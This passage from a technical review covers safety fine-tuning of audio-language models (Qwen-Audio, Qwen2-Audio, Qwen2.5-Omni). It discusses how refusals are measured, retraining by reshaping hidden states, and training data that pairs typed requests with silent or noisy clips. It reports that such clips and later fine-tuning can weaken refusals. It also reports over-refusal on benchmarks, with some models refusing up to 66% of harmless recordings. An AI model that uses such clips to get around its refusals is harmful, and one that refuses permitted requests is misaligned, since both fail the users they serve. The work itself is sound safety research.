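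The size of such gains also depends on how researchers count refusals. Across 15 combinations of model and layer, Yin and colleagues found an average gain of 41 percentage points when they searched for stock refusal phrases, but only 8 when a language model judged the responses. The judge also counted indirect refusals, and the models had already given many of those before the repair.

Identifying refusals by matching stock phrases can also make them look more common than they are. *When the Defense Writes the Refusal* (2026) audited 28,000 answers from models with various defences and found 54.6 times as many keyword matches as estimated refusals. Most of the excess arose because one defence added its own safety wording. MARS's refusal rates and SARSteer's balanced refusal rates rely on phrase matching, although Lin and colleagues used a language model to judge harmful answers.

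### Retraining the backbone

Changing the model's weights avoids the need to intervene each time it answers. In 2025 work on reshaping hidden states, Yang and colleagues trained three generations of Qwen audio-language models to separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

GPT-4-Turbo made harmless versions of 700 harmful questions by changing one to three words in each. For example, a question about teaching a dog to kill cats became one about teaching it to befriend them. All the questions were then converted to speech.

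To find the change that produces a refusal, they ran the harmful questions with a typed note asking the model to refuse. They then subtracted the average final hidden state for the harmless questions from the average for these runs. To form a safety vector $\Delta$, they kept the parts of this difference that most raised the score for "I", the usual first word of a refusal, and set the rest to zero.

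Training then moves each question's final state $V_\theta(d)$ towards a fixed target:

$$V^*(d) = \begin{cases} V_{\theta_0}(d) + \Delta & \text{if } d \text{ is harmful} \\ V_{\theta_0}(d) - \Delta & \text{if } d \text{ is harmless} \end{cases}$$

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_d \lVert V_\theta(d) - V^*(d) \rVert^2 + \lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert^2$$

Here $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights and $\theta$ for the new ones. The last term penalises large changes to the weights. After training, Qwen2-Audio refused 2.06% of harmless questions with this term and 9.14% without it.

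The next table shows the share of all answers that were harmful before and after training, and the share of harmless questions refused. Qwen-Audio does not accept audio without text.

| Model | Speech with typed instruction | Text only | Speech only | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 56.65% → 7.54% | 19.49% → 0.46% | Not applicable | 1.14% → 2.51% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 28.11% → 5.94% | 10.93% → 2.80% | 6.17% → 2.40% | 1.31% → 2.06% |
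| Qwen2.5-Omni | 10.00% → 2.06% | 13.09% → 2.69% | 8.63% → 1.66% | 1.66% → 2.17% |

Over-refusal rose by an average of 0.88 percentage points. The other drawback was that Qwen-Audio's score for spoken conversation fell from 6.03 to 5.43 out of 10. The two newer models' scores barely changed.

The retrained models refused more typed questions in the text-only tests, even though every training question was spoken. This is encouraging for typed requests with clips attached, but Yang and colleagues did not test the retrained models with silence or noise, so it is unknown whether the improvement would hold with such clips.

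Training on spoken refusals does not always help with typed requests. When Yang and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning to train Qwen2-Audio on 1,400 spoken questions with full written answers, the share of harmful answers to typed questions rose from 10.93% to 36.11%.

The reshaping method also seems to need a fair amount of data. Lin and colleagues tried it on Qwen2-Audio with only 100 examples, and the rate of harmful answers to spoken questions did not fall (51.6% before and 52.4% after). A successful repair may not last, because Roh and colleagues found that further training on harmless audio can weaken refusal, so a developer would need to repeat the safety tests after any later training.

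### Safety data with empty clips

The most direct training remedy is to show the model typed requests with meaningless clips and teach it to respond as it should without them. The examples need to cover four cases:

| Typed request | No clip | Silence or noise |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuse | Refuse |
| Harmless | Answer | Answer |

Harmless requests with clips are as important in the training set as harmful ones. Suppose a developer adds 1,000 harmful requests with silence to a training set in which every harmless request comes without a clip. The model could get all 1,000 right by learning to refuse whenever it receives silence. If half the requests with silence were harmless, that rule would be wrong for half of them, and the model would have to use the text of the request to decide whether to refuse.

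The harmless requests should also resemble the harmful ones in wording. Yang and colleagues tested this with a simpler form of training that taught only the first word of each answer. Qwen-Audio refused 7.83% of harmless test questions after training with their closely matched harmless questions and 18.06% after training with unrelated ones.

The clips should vary in length, loudness and position in the prompt, because digital silence and noise at different levels produce very different spectrograms. Some kinds of clip should appear only in the final test, to show whether the model has learned a general rule. The training set also needs ordinary questions about sounds, or the model might learn to ignore all audio.

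Yang and colleagues' method suggests a version that needs no labels for harmful and harmless requests. For a typed request $t$ and an empty clip $a$, training could minimise

$$\lVert V_\theta(t, a) - V_{\theta_0}(t) \rVert^2$$

This method moves the model's final state with the clip towards the original model's final state without it, so a request should get the same response with or without the clip. The model would also repeat any mistakes the original model made on text alone, including harmful answers.

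Existing results do not show how well either approach would work, although some developers may already include empty clips in safety data they have not described publicly.

### The cost of refusing too much

Many audio-language models already refuse too many harmless requests. *AOR-Bench* tested twelve of them on its harmless recordings, and the rate of wrongful refusals ranged from 17.8% for Qwen2-Audio to 66.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

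The benchmark also tested each model on the speech without its background, where the right response was to refuse. Qwen2-Audio refused 83.4% of these harmful recordings and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 82.6%, as calculated from the benchmark's combined scores. Gemini refused nearly four times as many harmless recordings as Qwen2-Audio, but no more of the harmful ones.

Broad safety instructions can make models refuse more harmless requests. In *AOR-Bench*, a system prompt that stressed safety produced the highest refusal rates on harmless recordings, in some cases 100%. Lin and colleagues found a similar effect when they adapted AdaShield, a safety prompt written for vision-language models. In Qwen2.5-Omni, it lowered the rate of harmful answers from 42.0% to 25.2% but raised the refusal rate on harmless requests from 0% to 54.4%. SARSteer lowered the rate of harmful answers less, to 31.2%,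 but the model refused only 0.8% of harmless requests.

Asking GPT-Audio to reason about the background before answering cut its wrongful refusals from 43.0% to 18.0%. This would not help with silence, which has no background to consider.

All the recordings in *AOR-Bench* contain speech, so a repair for empty clips needs a separate over-refusal test. The test should include borderline harmless requests, because blank images made several vision-language models refuse many more of them. If a repaired model refuses 2% of harmless typed requests without a clip but 10% of the same requests with silence, it has learned to treat silence as a sign of danger.
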